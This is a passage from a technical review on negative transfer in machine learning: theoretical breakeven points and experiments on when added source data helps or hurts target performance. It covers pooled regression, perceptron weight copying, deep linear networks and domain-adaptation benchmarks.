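If the source and target don't share a best classifier, more source data leads towards a classifier that is not the best for the target. Let b be the excess target error of the best source classifier. Hanneke and Kpotufe analyse a method that uses the source-trained classifier unless it does clearly worse on the target examples than the target-trained one. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the method's excess target error is no larger than the target-only error, and also no larger than b plus a term that shrinks as the source sample grows.

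In this guarantee, source data stops mattering when the target-only error falls to b. With very noisy labels, the target-only error shrinks like √(d/n), so the cut-off is around d/b². With clean labels, it shrinks like d/n, so the cut-off is around d/b. If d = 100 and b = 0.05, the cut-off is about 40,000 target labels when they are very noisy and 2,000 when they are clean, ignoring constants. The noisy-label cut-off has the same form as that of Ben-David and colleagues, but b measures only the harm that the best source classifier does on the target. In the example with the threshold at ½, b is zero although A is ½.

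*Minimax Lower Bounds for Transfer Learning* (Mousavi Kalan, Fabian and colleagues, 2020) studies what any method could achieve when the best source and target models differ. Its results are for regression, which means predicting numbers rather than classes, and cover linear models and networks with one hidden layer in which one of the two layers of weights is already known. For a linear model, let d be roughly the number of unknown weights, σ² the variance of the label noise, and Δ the root-mean-square difference between the predictions of the true source and target models on target inputs. The table shows limits on the worst-case excess error among problems where this difference is at most Δ. The factor r is larger when source inputs vary more than target inputs do.

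| Distance between the models | No method can guarantee an excess error below |
|---|---|
| Δ² ≥ 0.69σ²d/n | σ²d/(256n) |
| In between | (Δ²/100)(1 − 0.8nΔ²/(σ²d)) |
| Δ² < σ²d/(2,025(n + rm)) | Δ²/1,000 + 0.006σ²d/(n + rm) |

The first two limits do not contain m, so even unlimited source data cannot bring the error below them. With 100 weights, σ = 1 and Δ = 0.5, the first limit applies from about 277 target labels. This does not prove that source data is useless there, because ordinary least squares on a large target sample has an excess error of about σ²d/n, and the limit allows source data to reduce that error by a factor of up to 256.

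Mousavi Kalan and colleagues tested the pattern on simulated data with 200 inputs, 30 outputs and 50 target examples. Extra source examples kept lowering the error when the source model was very close to the target model, but the error levelled off when it was far away. In a second simulation, they used 300 source and 20 target examples and gradually increased the distance between the models. The error first grew with the square of the distance and then levelled off, as the theory predicts. They chose the weight on the source using 50 further target examples, so someone with only 20 labels could not reproduce this result.

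They also trained a small network to distinguish cat breeds and applied it to other image tasks without any target labels. Its error rose as the tasks grew more distant, from big cats to butterflies to planes. Dog breeds were the closest task but did not have the lowest error, which they attribute to noisier labels. These results support their measure of distance, but they cover only four pairs of tasks and do not show how many target labels make a source useless.

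Later work has closed most of the gap between the upper and lower limits for linear regression. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024), in *Help Me Help You*, show that the best possible guarantee is, up to constants, the smaller of σ²d/n and Δ² plus a term that shrinks as the source grows. With a large enough source, the cut-off is therefore around

n = σ²d/Δ².

For 100 weights, σ = 1 and Δ = 0.5, this is 400 target labels, and halving Δ raises it to 1,600. With a single weight, it equals s²/D², as for the clinics. *The Statistical Cost of Adaptation in Multi-Source Transfer Learning* (2026) derives a similar rule for estimating d parameters when the size of the source's bias is known. With one source, one need only consider ignoring it or pooling all the data.

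These theorems ignore constant factors, so they are consistent with the clinics example, where the best weight was always somewhere in between. If the source is unlimited and only the size of its bias is known, the best weighted average can at most halve the squared error of the better sample alone. At 16 target patients, for example, it halves the error of either sample alone, from 0.0625 to 0.031. The entire smooth taper falls within this factor of two, so it doesn't show up in theorems that ignore constants. But halving the error can be worth as much as doubling the number of labels, so source data that is "useless" in this sense can still help someone with few labels.

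### When each sample supplies what the other lacks

In the 2024 paper, Hanneke and Kpotufe divide transfer problems into two regimes. In the weak regime, the better of the two samples alone does as well as both together, up to a constant factor. In the strong regime, using both can do far better than using either alone. This happens when several models do well on the source and a few target labels can rule out the ones that do poorly on the target.

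In one of their examples, a model may use only one of two features. In the target, the features are independent and only the first predicts the outcome. In the source, they are always equal, so no amount of source data can show which one matters. A model that relies on the second feature can be perfect on the source but have an excess squared error of about 2 on the target. With noise of variance 1, 50 target examples alone give an excess error of about 0.02. The same 50 examples are almost always enough to reject the second feature, and 10,000 source examples can then give an estimate of the first feature's weight with an error of about 0.0001.

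In such a problem, the first few target labels make the source data far more valuable. The source data remains the main contributor to accuracy until there are about as many target examples as source examples. A cut-off based on the worst model that fits the source data would not reflect this, because that model is very bad even with unlimited source data.

Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that the strong regime cannot occur when both the loss and the family of models are convex, as in ordinary linear regression. In their example, restricting models to one feature breaks convexity, because averaging a model that uses the first feature with one that uses the second gives a model that uses both. But they compare the samples using a single summary of how source error translates into target error, and more detailed assumptions can reveal further gains.

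*Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) gives such a case. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The paper assumes that the source and target have the same true weights, and that the variation in their inputs falls off across many directions according to power laws. Under certain conditions on these power laws, the best achievable error falls strictly faster with both datasets than with either alone. This is very likely because the source determines some of the weights well and the target determines others. *On a synergistic learning phenomenon in nonparametric domain adaptation* (2025) finds a similar benefit under covariate shift when the model is a flexible curve with no fixed formula, but the benefit depends on the relative sizes of the source and target samples.

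The 2026 paper proves that ridge regression can still achieve the faster rate when the learner has only the target examples and the model trained on the source, without the source data itself.

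## Where exactly does transfer turn harmful in models that can be solved?

The negative transfer gap is the difference between the error with the source and the error without it, and upper bounds like those behind Ben-David and colleagues' cut-off do not determine its sign. If the bounds are 0.30 with the source and 0.20 without it, the true errors could still be 0.10 and 0.15, so the source would help. Finding the breakeven point requires both true errors.

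A few simple models have exact formulas for their error. Most derivations let the number of features and the number of examples grow together in a fixed proportion, such as three examples per feature. As both grow, the error depends less on which examples were drawn and approaches a single value. The formulas already match simulations with 100 features, but they need strong assumptions. The inputs usually follow a normal distribution, the learner is linear or nearly so, and training usually minimises the squared error.

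Below, n is the number of target examples, m the number of source examples and d the number of features. The features are uncorrelated with variance 1 unless otherwise noted. Errors are excess squared errors, which leave out the noise that no model could predict.

### Pooling two regressions

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics*, studied linear regression in which the outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance σ². The source and the target have different true weights, which is concept shift. Let D² be the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of weights, which is also the target error of a model that uses the true source weights.

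They train a small linear network with one shared hidden unit and a separate output weight for each dataset. Under their assumptions the two output weights come out almost equal, so the network does nearly the same as pooling. (With two or more hidden units, it can fit each dataset separately, and the source has no effect at all.) The target examples alone give an error of σ²d/(n − d). Writing N for n + m, the pooled error is

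σ²d/(N − d) + D² (m/N)² [1 + dn/(m(N − d))].

Apart from the factor in square brackets, this is the same sum of variance and squared bias as for the two clinics. A source example pulls the weights only in the direction of its own inputs, so a small source sample pulls them unevenly, which adds more squared error than an even pull would.

Subtracting one error from the other gives three regimes. Pooling helps with any amount of source data if

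D² ≤ σ²d/(n − d),

and it hurts from the first source example if

D² ≥ σ²n/(n − d).

Between these values, source data helps up to a certain number of examples and hurts beyond that. The lower threshold is the target-only error, because unlimited source data produces the source weights, whose error is D². The upper threshold is slightly above the noise variance, and past it the shift distorts a typical source outcome by more than noise distorts a target outcome. The two-clinic example has the same regimes, with thresholds at s²/n and s²(1 + 1/n).

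Yang and colleagues describe the shift by a number μ, where D² averages 2μ². In their main example there are 100 features and 300 target examples, and the noise has a standard deviation of ½. The target-only error is then 0.125, and the thresholds are μ = 0.25 and μ = 0.433. Their formula gives these values:

| Shift μ | D² | Lowest error, with the source examples needed | Breakeven number of source examples | Error with unlimited source data |
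|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.069, with about 700 | None: pooling always helps | 0.080 |
| 0.30 | 0.180 | 0.102, with about 200 | 836 | 0.180 |
| 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.114, with about 120 | 319 | 0.245 |
| 0.40 | 0.320 | 0.122, with about 60 | 124 | 0.320 |
| 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.125, with none | None: pooling always hurts | 0.405 |

In the middle regime, too much source data can raise the error by more than the best amount lowers it. At μ = 0.35, the best amount lowers the error by 9%, while unlimited source data nearly doubles it.

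One can also solve for the number of target labels. With unlimited source data, the breakeven point is

n = d + σ²d/D².

With 100 weights, σ = 1 and D = 0.5, the breakeven point is 500 labels, whereas the theorems that ignore constant factors give 400. The extra 100 labels, one per weight, appear because ordinary least squares needs more examples than features before its error is finite.

Covariate shift alone cannot cause negative transfer in this model. If the true weights are the same, the bias is zero, and extra examples always reduce the variance. Yang and colleagues found that a shifted source can even be better than an unshifted one when the source has fewer examples than the target, though it is worse when the source has more. Their comparison covers shifted sources whose features vary more than the target's in some directions and less in others, with the ratios of source to target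 variance multiplying to one.

They also trained neural networks with a shared feature layer on pairs of text datasets, such as film reviews and customer reviews. With 1,000 target examples and between 100 and 3,000 source examples, some sources helped and others hurt. In 15 cases, they added source data gradually and stopped when performance dropped. This reduced computation by 65% compared with ordinary training, without lowering accuracy.

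### Copying the weights of a source classifier

A perceptron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed function, such as the sign function, which gives one of two classes. Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *Phase Transitions in Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Perceptrons*, analysed transfer between two perceptrons. Task similarity is cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two tasks' true weight vectors. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The learner copies a random share of the source-trained weights, freezes them, and fits the rest to the target examples.

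Suppose the learner fits a linear model to labels of +1 and −1 by least squares, without any penalty on large weights. The labels contain no noise, but a straight line cannot reproduce a sign. Even the best linear fit misses by 1 − 2/π, or 0.36, on average, and the part it misses acts like noise. The target-only error is therefore 0.36/(n/d − 1). Copying all the source weights gives an error of 0.36/(m/d − 1) from the limited source sample, plus (4/π)(1 − cos θ) from the difference between the tasks. The two are equal when

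cos θ = 1 − 0.285 × [1/(n/d − 1) − 1/(m/d − 1)].

Copying helps above this similarity and hurts below it. The formula requires more examples than features in both datasets.

With unlimited source data, the critical similarity is 0.71 (an angle of 44 degrees) for two target examples per feature and 0.93 (22 degrees) for five. The critical similarity is higher when the source is smaller. It rises from 0.71 to 0.81 with four source and two target examples per feature, and copying never helps if the source has no more examples than the target. With unlimited source data, the rule is the same as for pooling, because in both cases the source weights replace whatever the model could have learned from the target examples.

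These thresholds are for squared error. For classification error, Dhifallah and Lu prove that some copying helps when the similarity is above about 0.78 with two target examples per feature, and above 0.94 with five. Their proof does not rule out a benefit at lower similarities, but in their simulations the proven threshold was the true boundary for most sample sizes. At a similarity of 0.9, a perfectly learned source classifier gets 14.4% of target cases wrong. A classifier trained on two target examples per feature gets 20.6% wrong, so the source helps. With five examples per feature, the target-only classifier gets 11.5% wrong, and copying the source hurts.

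Below the threshold for squared error, it is best to copy none of the weights, and above it, all of them. This is partly because copying is a crude form of transfer. Dhifallah and Lu also analysed a softer method, in which a penalty pulls the target weights towards the source weights without fixing them. In a regression example with a similarity of 0.75, the soft method had the lowest error for every number of target examples they tried, while copying half the weights helped only when there were few. Copying all the weights was best when the tasks were almost identical, and using no source was best when they had very little in common. However, these comparisons used a fixed penalty strength. If it could be lowered to zero, the soft method would at least match the target-only model.

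### Freezing the features of a deep linear network

People usually transfer a neural network by reusing the features it has learned, which pooling and copying leave out. *Features are fate* studies this kind of transfer in a deep linear network, which has several layers of weights but no nonlinear steps between them. The network can compute only a weighted sum of its inputs, but it still learns features in its hidden layers. The source and target weights both have length 1, with an angle θ between them, and source data is unlimited.

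If the network starts from very small random weights, pretraining reduces its hidden features to a single one, the source function itself. A linear probe can then only multiply the source function by a number. It can match the part of the target function that lies along the source, but the rest remains as an error of sin² θ, however many target labels there are. (A further term shrinks in proportion to 1/n and is negligible here.) Training from scratch has no such limit, but it has to learn all d weights. With γ = n/d target examples per feature, its error is

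(1 − γ) + γσ²/(1 − γ) if γ < 1, and σ²/(γ − 1) if γ > 1.

With fewer than one example per feature, the first term comes from directions the target inputs do not cover, where the network leaves its weights at zero. Setting the error equal to sin² θ gives the breakeven angle, beyond which the frozen features hurt. The table uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its last column replaces the baseline with ridge regression using the best possible penalty, whose error E satisfies E² + (γ + σ² − 1)E = σ².

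| Target examples per feature | Error of training from scratch | Breakeven angle | Breakeven angle against the best ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 72° | 72° |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 47° | 47° |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 37° | 33° |
| 1 | Infinite | None: the source always helps | 25° |
| 1.2 | 0.20 | 27° | 20° |
| 2 | 0.04 | 11.5° | 11° |
| 5 | 0.01 | 6° | 6° |

With half an example per feature, a source can be 47 degrees away and still break even, but with two examples it has to be within 11.5 degrees.

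Between 0.96 and 1.04 examples per feature, even a source at a right angle to the target, which carries no useful information about it, beats training from scratch. Training from scratch does very badly in this range. With about as many examples as features, the network can only just fit every example, and it needs very large weights to fit the noise. In a simulation with 500 features, a tuned penalty on large weights removed the apparent benefit of transfer. The simulation chose the penalty with the lowest true error, which someone with few labels could not do, but the last column of the table shows that the penalty has a large effect only near one example per feature.

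Adding a penalty to the linear probe does not help. The probe learns only one number, and shrinking it discards part of what was correctly learned from the source.

The same reasoning gave fairly good predictions for a small nonlinear network. The target function came from a network with 100 hidden units, and the source function used only some of those units. *Features are fate* estimates the breakeven number of target examples by comparing the part of the target function that the frozen features cannot express with the error of training from scratch. That error fell roughly as n to the power −1.18, where n is the number of target examples, and the estimate became more accurate as n grew. In one case where the source lacked 90% of the units, pretraining that kept the weights closer to their random starting values avoided negative transfer, very likely because it preserved features that the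 source task did not need.

### The 60-degree threshold for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning the same deep linear network gives a breakeven angle of 60 degrees for any number of target examples below one per feature. Training on the target changes the network's weights only in directions that the target inputs cover. In the remaining share of directions, 1 − γ, fine-tuning keeps the source weights, whereas training from scratch keeps weights of zero. The squared distance from the target weights to zero is 1, and to the source weights it is 2 − 2 cos θ. Fine-tuning therefore changes the error by

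(1 − γ)(1 − 2 cos θ),

which is negative, and so an improvement, if θ is below 60 degrees. More target examples shrink the effect but do not change its sign. Above one example per feature, the target data determine every weight and the source has no effect, provided that training continues until the fit stops improving.

The same source can therefore help with a linear probe and hurt with fine-tuning, or the reverse. Both cases occur with noise of 0.2, as before. With half an example per feature and an angle of 50 degrees, the error is 0.54 when training from scratch, 0.59 with the probe and 0.40 with fine-tuning, so only fine-tuning helps. With a tenth of an example per feature and an angle of 65 degrees, the error is 0.90 from scratch, 0.82 with the probe and 1.04 with fine-tuning, so only the probe helps.

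When the source weights or features replace what could be learned from the target data, the breakeven point moves as labels are added, because the alternative is a model that improves with every label. In fine-tuning, they replace the zeros that a network trained from scratch keeps wherever it has no data. Those weights stay at zero without the source, so the breakeven point doesn't move.

Several other models lead to the same threshold. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) studies models that fit the target data exactly while staying as close as possible to the source model. Transfer is negative when the shift is at least as large as the target signal. If the source and target weights have equal length, this means the angle between them is 60 degrees or more. Below that threshold, the benefit peaks at a certain number of source examples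 and shrinks as more are added.

*Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal* considers the softer method, with a penalty that pulls the target weights towards the source weights. If the target-only baseline has an equally strong penalty pulling towards zero, whether the source helps depends on the quality of the source model, but not on the number of target examples, their noise or the strength of the penalty. If the source data also has noise of 0.2 and the learner fits it without a penalty, the breakeven angle is 57 degrees with half a source example per feature, 26 degrees with 0.95, and 59 degrees with two. The angle dips because the unpenalised source model is at its worst near one example per feature.

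A source beyond 60 degrees hurts only because fine-tuning starts from its weights at full strength. Multiplying those weights by a positive number c before fine-tuning makes them helpful whenever c is below 2 cos θ, which is about 0.52 at 75 degrees. For the same reason, *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal* recommends training the source model with a heavier penalty than is best for the source task alone, unless the target signal along the source direction is stronger than the source signal. Heavier penalties also did better in its experiments on images and news articles.

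*Learning Curves for Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (Karakida and Akaho, 2021) extends the analysis to networks so wide that training barely changes any single weight. Such a network behaves like a linear regression on a huge, fixed set of features. It trains first on the source and then on the target, with no noise in either. When there is far more source data than target data, the final error is 2(1 − similarity) times the error from training on the target alone. A similarity of 0.9 cuts the error by 80%, a similarity of 0.5 leaves it unchanged, and an unrelated source (a similarity of 0) doubles it.

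In their model, some features vary more than others, so the amount of target data matters. A source with far fewer examples than the target can hurt even if the two functions are identical. The network cannot learn the finer details of the function from a small source sample, so it very likely gets them wrong, and those details are also the hardest to correct with target data. If the source and target have equally many examples of the same function, training on the source first always helps. The claim that more target data never changes whether transfer helps or hurts therefore depends on all the features having the same variance.

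### When a distant dataset is a good source

*Features are fate* proves that the distance between the two datasets can be a very poor predictor of the breakeven point when features are frozen. A common measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is larger when two distributions are easier to tell apart from examples. If the inputs have the same distribution in both domains, as they do here, the divergence equals D²/(2σ²).

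In the proof, the target function is the source function multiplied by a large negative number. The divergence between the two grows without limit as that number grows in magnitude. But the frozen features can still express the target function perfectly, because the final layer only has to learn a different multiple.

For example, suppose the target weights are exactly the reverse of the source weights. With noise of 0.2, the divergence is 50. The linear probe flips the sign and does as well as if the two tasks had been identical. In the table above, with two target examples per feature, the probe breaks even at 11.5 degrees, where the divergence is only 0.5. A source can therefore be useless at a divergence of 0.5 and excellent at 50. (The theorem makes the same claim about another measure, the Dudley metric, but this cannot be right because that metric never exceeds 2.)

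The proof does not carry over to fine-tuning. A reversed source is the worst possible starting point for fine-tuning because every weight that the target data do not correct has the wrong sign. In this model, fine-tuning helps exactly when the divergence is below 1/(2σ²), or 12.5 in the example, which corresponds to the 60-degree threshold. So whether a distance between datasets indicates that transfer will help depends on how the learner uses the source.

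### Thresholds that depend on a poor baseline

Results for models without a penalty conflict when labels are very noisy. *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2024) studies pooling when there are more features than examples and the model fits every example exactly. In some cases with weak signal and high noise, adding source data always hurts. With a stronger signal, it helps as long as the shift is small enough relative to the signal. But in *Features are fate*, frozen source features always help if the noise is at least as strong as the signal and there are fewer target examples than features.

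The baseline explains the apparent contradiction. With this much noise, the formula for training from scratch gives an error that starts at 1 and rises with every example, even one from the target. A model that always predicted zero would do better. Pooling adds examples to this failing method and makes it worse, whereas freezing the features leaves only one number to fit and so avoids the failure. Neither result is strong evidence of whether the source contains useful information. Giving the source less weight would not help, because Song and colleagues' model fits every example exactly.

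A well-chosen penalty prevents the baseline's error from rising with more data, but it barely changes many of the thresholds. In Yang and colleagues' example, if the target weights have length 1, the best ridge penalty lowers the target-only error from 0.125 to 0.106. Pooling unlimited source data without a penalty then helps up to a shift of 0.23, down from 0.25. When Dhifallah and Lu repeated their simulations with a mild penalty and with a different loss function, the best share of weights to copy still jumped from none to all at a critical similarity.

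The 60-degree threshold also holds when the learner uses the best penalty both with and without the source. Pulling the weights towards the source is then the same problem as pulling them towards zero, except that the distance left to learn is D rather than the length of the target weights. The shorter distance gives the lower error for any number of target examples. The source now also has a small effect above one example per feature. With two target examples per feature, noise of 0.2 and an angle of 30 degrees, it reduces the error from 0.037 to 0.032.

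## What happens in experiments that increase the shift step by step?

The exact formulas cover linear or nearly linear learners. For ordinary neural networks, researchers have to find the breakeven point by experiment, making the source less and less like the target while keeping everything else fixed. Existing datasets are poorly suited to this because any two differ in many ways at once. Wang and colleagues therefore took ordinary pairs of image datasets and damaged a growing share of the source data.

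### Damaging the source by degrees

Their most detailed results, from 2018, use Office-31, a collection of pictures of 31 kinds of object that come from Amazon's website, a webcam or a DSLR camera. In the runs described here, the DSLR pictures are the target and either the webcam or the Amazon pictures are the source. The webcam and DSLR pictures are very similar to begin with, while Amazon's are product shots.

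Each source picture has a probability e, called the corruption rate, of receiving random changes such as noise, rotation or flipping. Independently, its label has a probability e of being replaced with one picked at random. At e = 0.3, about half of the source examples keep both their original picture and label.

The experiment used half of the DSLR pictures for training and half for testing. The learner received all the training pictures, plus the labels for 0, 10, 30 or 50% of them. The DSLR set has 498 pictures, so 10, 30 and 50% come to about 25, 75 and 125 labels, or an average of 0.8, 2.4 and 4.0 per class. With 25 labels, at least six of the 31 classes have no labelled target example.

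The learner was a domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN, which has three parts. A feature extractor turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features. A classifier predicts the object from those features and is trained on the labelled pictures from both domains. A discriminator predicts from the same features whether a picture came from the source or the target. Training adjusts the extractor so that the classifier does well and the discriminator does badly. If this works, source and target features have the same distribution, and a rule learned on source features should also work on the target.

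The target-only baseline is a DANN that uses the labelled DSLR pictures in place of the source data, and both versions start from ImageNet weights. The baseline classifies about 50%, 80% and 89% of the test pictures correctly with 0.8, 2.4 and 4.0 labels per class, respectively.

### Where the gap crosses zero

The table gives the negative transfer gap in percentage points of accuracy, averaged over five repeats. Positive values mean the source data lowered accuracy. The last column gives the breakeven rates, linearly interpolated between neighbouring corruption rates.

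| Source | Labels per class | e = 0 | e = 0.3 | e = 0.7 | e = 0.9 | Breakeven e (interpolated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam | 0.8 | −48.7 | −37.8 | −23.6 | +1.6 | 0.89 |
| Webcam | 2.4 | −18.5 | −10.3 | +1.8 | +8.2 | 0.64 |
| Webcam | 4.0 | −11.7 | −3.2 | +3.8 | +10.4 | 0.48 |
| Amazon | 0.8 | −28.4 | −4.4 | +1.2 | +18.4 | 0.61 |
| Amazon | 2.4 | −1.5 | +6.5 | +8.9 | +28.4 | 0.06 |
| Amazon | 4.0 | +4.6 | +12.1 | +18.8 | +23.2 | None: harmful without corruption |

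With less than one label per class, the Webcam pictures help until the corruption rate reaches almost 0.9. With three more labels per class, they stop helping at a rate of about 0.5. The Amazon pictures differ more from the target to begin with, so they stop helping at lower corruption rates, and with four labels per class they hurt performance even when uncorrupted.

These breakeven rates are rough. The baseline doesn't use the source, so it should be the same at every corruption rate, but it varies by up to 2.4 points. Gaps of one or two points may be noise. Raising all the gaps for the Webcam source with four labels per class by two points would move the breakeven rate from 0.48 to 0.37, and lowering them by two points would move it to 0.60. The rate of 0.06 for Amazon could just as well be zero. The trend is much more reliable than any single number, because the gap grows with every increase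 in corruption and, with one exception, with every increase in labels.

DANN's accuracy never fell as labels were added, but the baseline's rose faster. This is probably partly because of how DANN combines the two datasets. The objective that Wang and colleagues give weights the average loss on the source pictures and the average loss on the labelled target pictures equally, so the source keeps half the weight however many target labels are added.

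For the two clinics, a fixed weight of one half on the source helps only if

D² + s²/m < 3s²/n.

With s = 1, D = 0.25 and unlimited source data, the breakeven point is 48 target patients. There is no breakeven point if the source data is given the best weight, which shrinks as target patients accumulate. A version of DANN that filters its source examples also gained about four points from the undamaged Amazon pictures, with the same four labels per class.

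*Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) finds a similar pattern in a mathematical model of pretraining. The source helps most when target data are scarce and the two tasks are similar. With plenty of target data, training from scratch can work better, because the pretrained features also contain noise from the source.

### Damaged pictures and damaged labels

In a further test of DANN and two other methods, Wang and colleagues damaged the Webcam pictures but left every label correct, which is close to pure covariate shift. The source data still improved accuracy by 29 to 34 points with 70% of the pictures damaged and 0.8 labels per class, and by 6 to 8 points with every picture damaged and 2.4 labels per class. By contrast, when they damaged 90% of the pictures and 90% of the labels, DANN lost 8 points at the same number of target labels.

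The comparison suggests that wrong labels caused most of the harm, although no run damaged the labels alone. It does not show that covariate shift is harmless, because the test used the most similar pair of domains and stopped at 2.4 labels per class, and a flipped or noisy picture of a mug is often still easy to recognise. With four labels per class, the undamaged Amazon pictures hurt performance even with their original labels. Rotated images with correct labels also hurt performance in De Silva and colleagues' experiments.

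Random labels are a mild form of concept shift. At e = 0.9, a source picture still has the right label 13% of the time and each of the 30 wrong labels 3% of the time. The most likely label for any picture is the same in the source and the target, so a learner with enough source data could recover the right rule. Random labels do harm because the source is finite and a large network can memorise the wrong ones. Systematic errors, such as labelling every laptop as a monitor, would probably do more damage at the same error rate, because more data would reinforce the mistake.

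Later work supports the idea that a change in the rule linking inputs to outputs matters more than a change in the inputs. *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (2025) simulates covariate shift with five input variables and between 100 and 10,000 source examples. Its estimator adjusts the amount of smoothing at each point based on the density of source and target data there. Source data greatly reduced the error when target examples were few. The benefit shrank as target examples were added, but source data did not increase the error, even at a test point outside the source's range.

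Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, varied the inputs and the rule separately. They trained a robot arm to push a T-shaped block into place by imitating demonstrations. The target data were demonstrations on the real robot and the source data came from a simulator:

| Real demonstrations | Successes in 20 trials, real data only | Successes in 20 trials, best mixture with simulated data |
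|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 50 | 10 | 19 |

Trained on 150 real demonstrations and no simulated data, the robot succeeded in all 20 trials. Adding simulated data lowered the score slightly, but by no more than the margin of error.

Wei and colleagues then replaced the real robot with a second simulator to control the shift, and varied six differences, including object colours, camera angle and the block's centre of mass. They used 50 target and 2,000 source demonstrations. Larger differences generally lowered performance. Matching the physics exactly raised the success rate by 15.5%, while colour shifts had the least effect. A difference in physics is a form of concept shift, because the same view of the block requires a different push.

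Making the two simulators look identical slightly lowered performance when their physics differed, because the network could no longer distinguish them and choose the right push for each. Adding a label for the simulator to the network's input removed the loss. When the physics matched, making the images identical helped. A difference in the inputs can therefore help a model trained on pooled data by allowing it to learn a separate rule for each domain. The sweep does not locate a breakeven point because Wei and colleagues report only the best mixture at each level of shift. Choosing the mixture after seeing the results hides most of the harm that a fixed mixture would do.

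### Eight methods on the same damaged data

Wang and colleagues also compared eight transfer methods with 70% of source pictures and 70% of source labels damaged. They labelled 10% of the target training data, up to three examples per class. The eight tasks included the Office-31 pairs, transfer from house numbers to handwritten digits, and transfer from drawings or computer-generated images to photographs. All the deep networks started from ImageNet weights except on the digit task, which used a much smaller network.

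They ran two older methods, TCA and KMM, on only four tasks. The table gives a separate average gap for those four tasks so that all eight methods can be compared.

| Method | How it borrows | Average gap, four tasks | Average gap, eight tasks | Tasks harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCA | Projects both datasets onto shared components | +13.2 | Not run | 3 of 4 |
| KMM | Gives more weight to source inputs that resemble the target's | +6.2 | Not run | 3 of 4 |
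| DAN | Penalises differences between source and target features | −5.1 | +0.1 | 5 of 8 |
| DCORAL | Penalises differences in how features vary together | −3.9 | 0.0 | 5 of 8 |
| DANN | Trains features to mislead a discriminator | −0.9 | +3.0 | 7 of 8 |
| PADA | As DANN, with less weight on source classes the target seems to lack | −1.4 | +2.0 | 7 of 8 |
| ADDA | As DANN, with a separate feature extractor for each domain | +0.4 | +4.4 | 7 of 8 |
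| GTA | Also learns to generate images from the features | −7.9 | −2.7 | 4 of 8 |

The averages are higher than the typical result because every method gained on the Webcam to DSLR task, where the six deep methods gained 18 to 21 points. On the other seven tasks, the six deep methods did worse with the source data than without it in 35 of 42 cases. GTA was the only one of the six to break even on average across those seven tasks.

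DANN, PADA and ADDA, which use a discriminator to align the two domains, degraded more than DAN and DCORAL, which use simpler measures of distance. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the discriminator methods align the domains better. If a source picture has no true counterpart in the target, alignment places it among target pictures of another class, and the classifier learns the wrong label for them. KMM probably did less harm than TCA because it can give a small weight to source inputs unlike those in the target. But KMM uses only the inputs, so it cannot detect a wrong label on an ordinary picture.

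### Changing one property of the images at a time

Rendering images by computer gives finer control than damaging photographs. Newell and Deng (2020), in *How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?*, rendered 15 datasets from 3D models of objects such as chairs, cars and aeroplanes. They could switch each of four properties between an easy and a hard setting: flat colours or detailed textures, colours typical of the object's class or random ones, a fixed or varying viewpoint, and fixed or varying lighting.

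They pretrained networks by self-supervision, in which a network learns from unlabelled images by solving an artificial task, such as working out how far someone has rotated an image. They then fine-tuned the networks on a growing number of labelled images and compared them with networks trained from scratch. Their measure of benefit is

utility = n̂/n − 1,

where n is the number of labels used for fine-tuning and n̂ is the number that training from scratch needs to reach the same accuracy. If a pretrained network with 100 labels matches one trained from scratch on 500, the utility is 4. The breakeven point is a utility of zero.

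For all four pretraining methods that Newell and Deng tried, utility was high with few labels and fell towards zero as labels accumulated. It reached zero while extra labels were still improving accuracy. They conclude that pretraining mainly reduces overfitting. The source data became unnecessary but not harmful, unlike the damaged Webcam pictures. This is what one would expect without a shift, and these runs had none, because the networks were pretrained on images from the same dataset they were later tested on.

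The four properties therefore changed how difficult the images were, not how far the source was from the target. Their effect depended on the pretraining method. Detailed textures raised the utility of CMC, which learns to match an image's brightness with its colours, while varying viewpoints lowered it. For AMDIM, which learns to match altered copies of an image, the effects were reversed. Methods that learn to reconstruct the whole image did worse with every added source of variation, perhaps because they use capacity on details that don't help identify the object.

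Newell and Deng tested the effect of shift by pretraining with AMDIM on one dataset and fine-tuning on another, using 250 to 4,000 labels, or 25 to 400 per class. Accuracy fell most consistently when the pretraining images all had the same viewpoint and the target images did not. They averaged the changes in accuracy over all these label counts, so the results rank the shifts but do not provide a breakeven point.

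Their results also show how much a source's measured usefulness depends on the method of adaptation. On the hardest dataset, a linear probe reached 75% accuracy after AMDIM pretraining and only 33% after rotation pretraining. With fine-tuning, however, rotation consistently had the higher utility. In the deep linear network, too, the same source could help with fine-tuning but hurt with a probe.

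More recent work has found that pretraining can hurt performance when the shift is large. *Physics-informed Temporal Alignment for Auto-regressive PDE Foundation Models* (2025) compares pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch at predicting physical systems such as flowing fluids. After fine-tuning, the pretrained networks did slightly better than those trained from scratch on datasets like the ones in pretraining, but generally worse on unfamiliar ones.

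Even a large sweep cannot locate the breakeven point without a target-only baseline. In *How many labels do you need?*, Saleh and Rahimi Azghadi (2026) pooled images from Australian reefs with up to 100 labelled images per class from three increasingly different marine datasets. With a linear probe on DINOv2, a general-purpose pretrained network, accuracy averaged over the three targets rose from 11% with no target labels to 73% with ten per class and 85% with a hundred. But the reef images had only two labels, fish or no fish, while the targets had six to 20 classes. No run left out the reef images, so the pretrained network and the target labels may account for these accuracies without any help from the reef data.

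### Concept shift in tables of numbers

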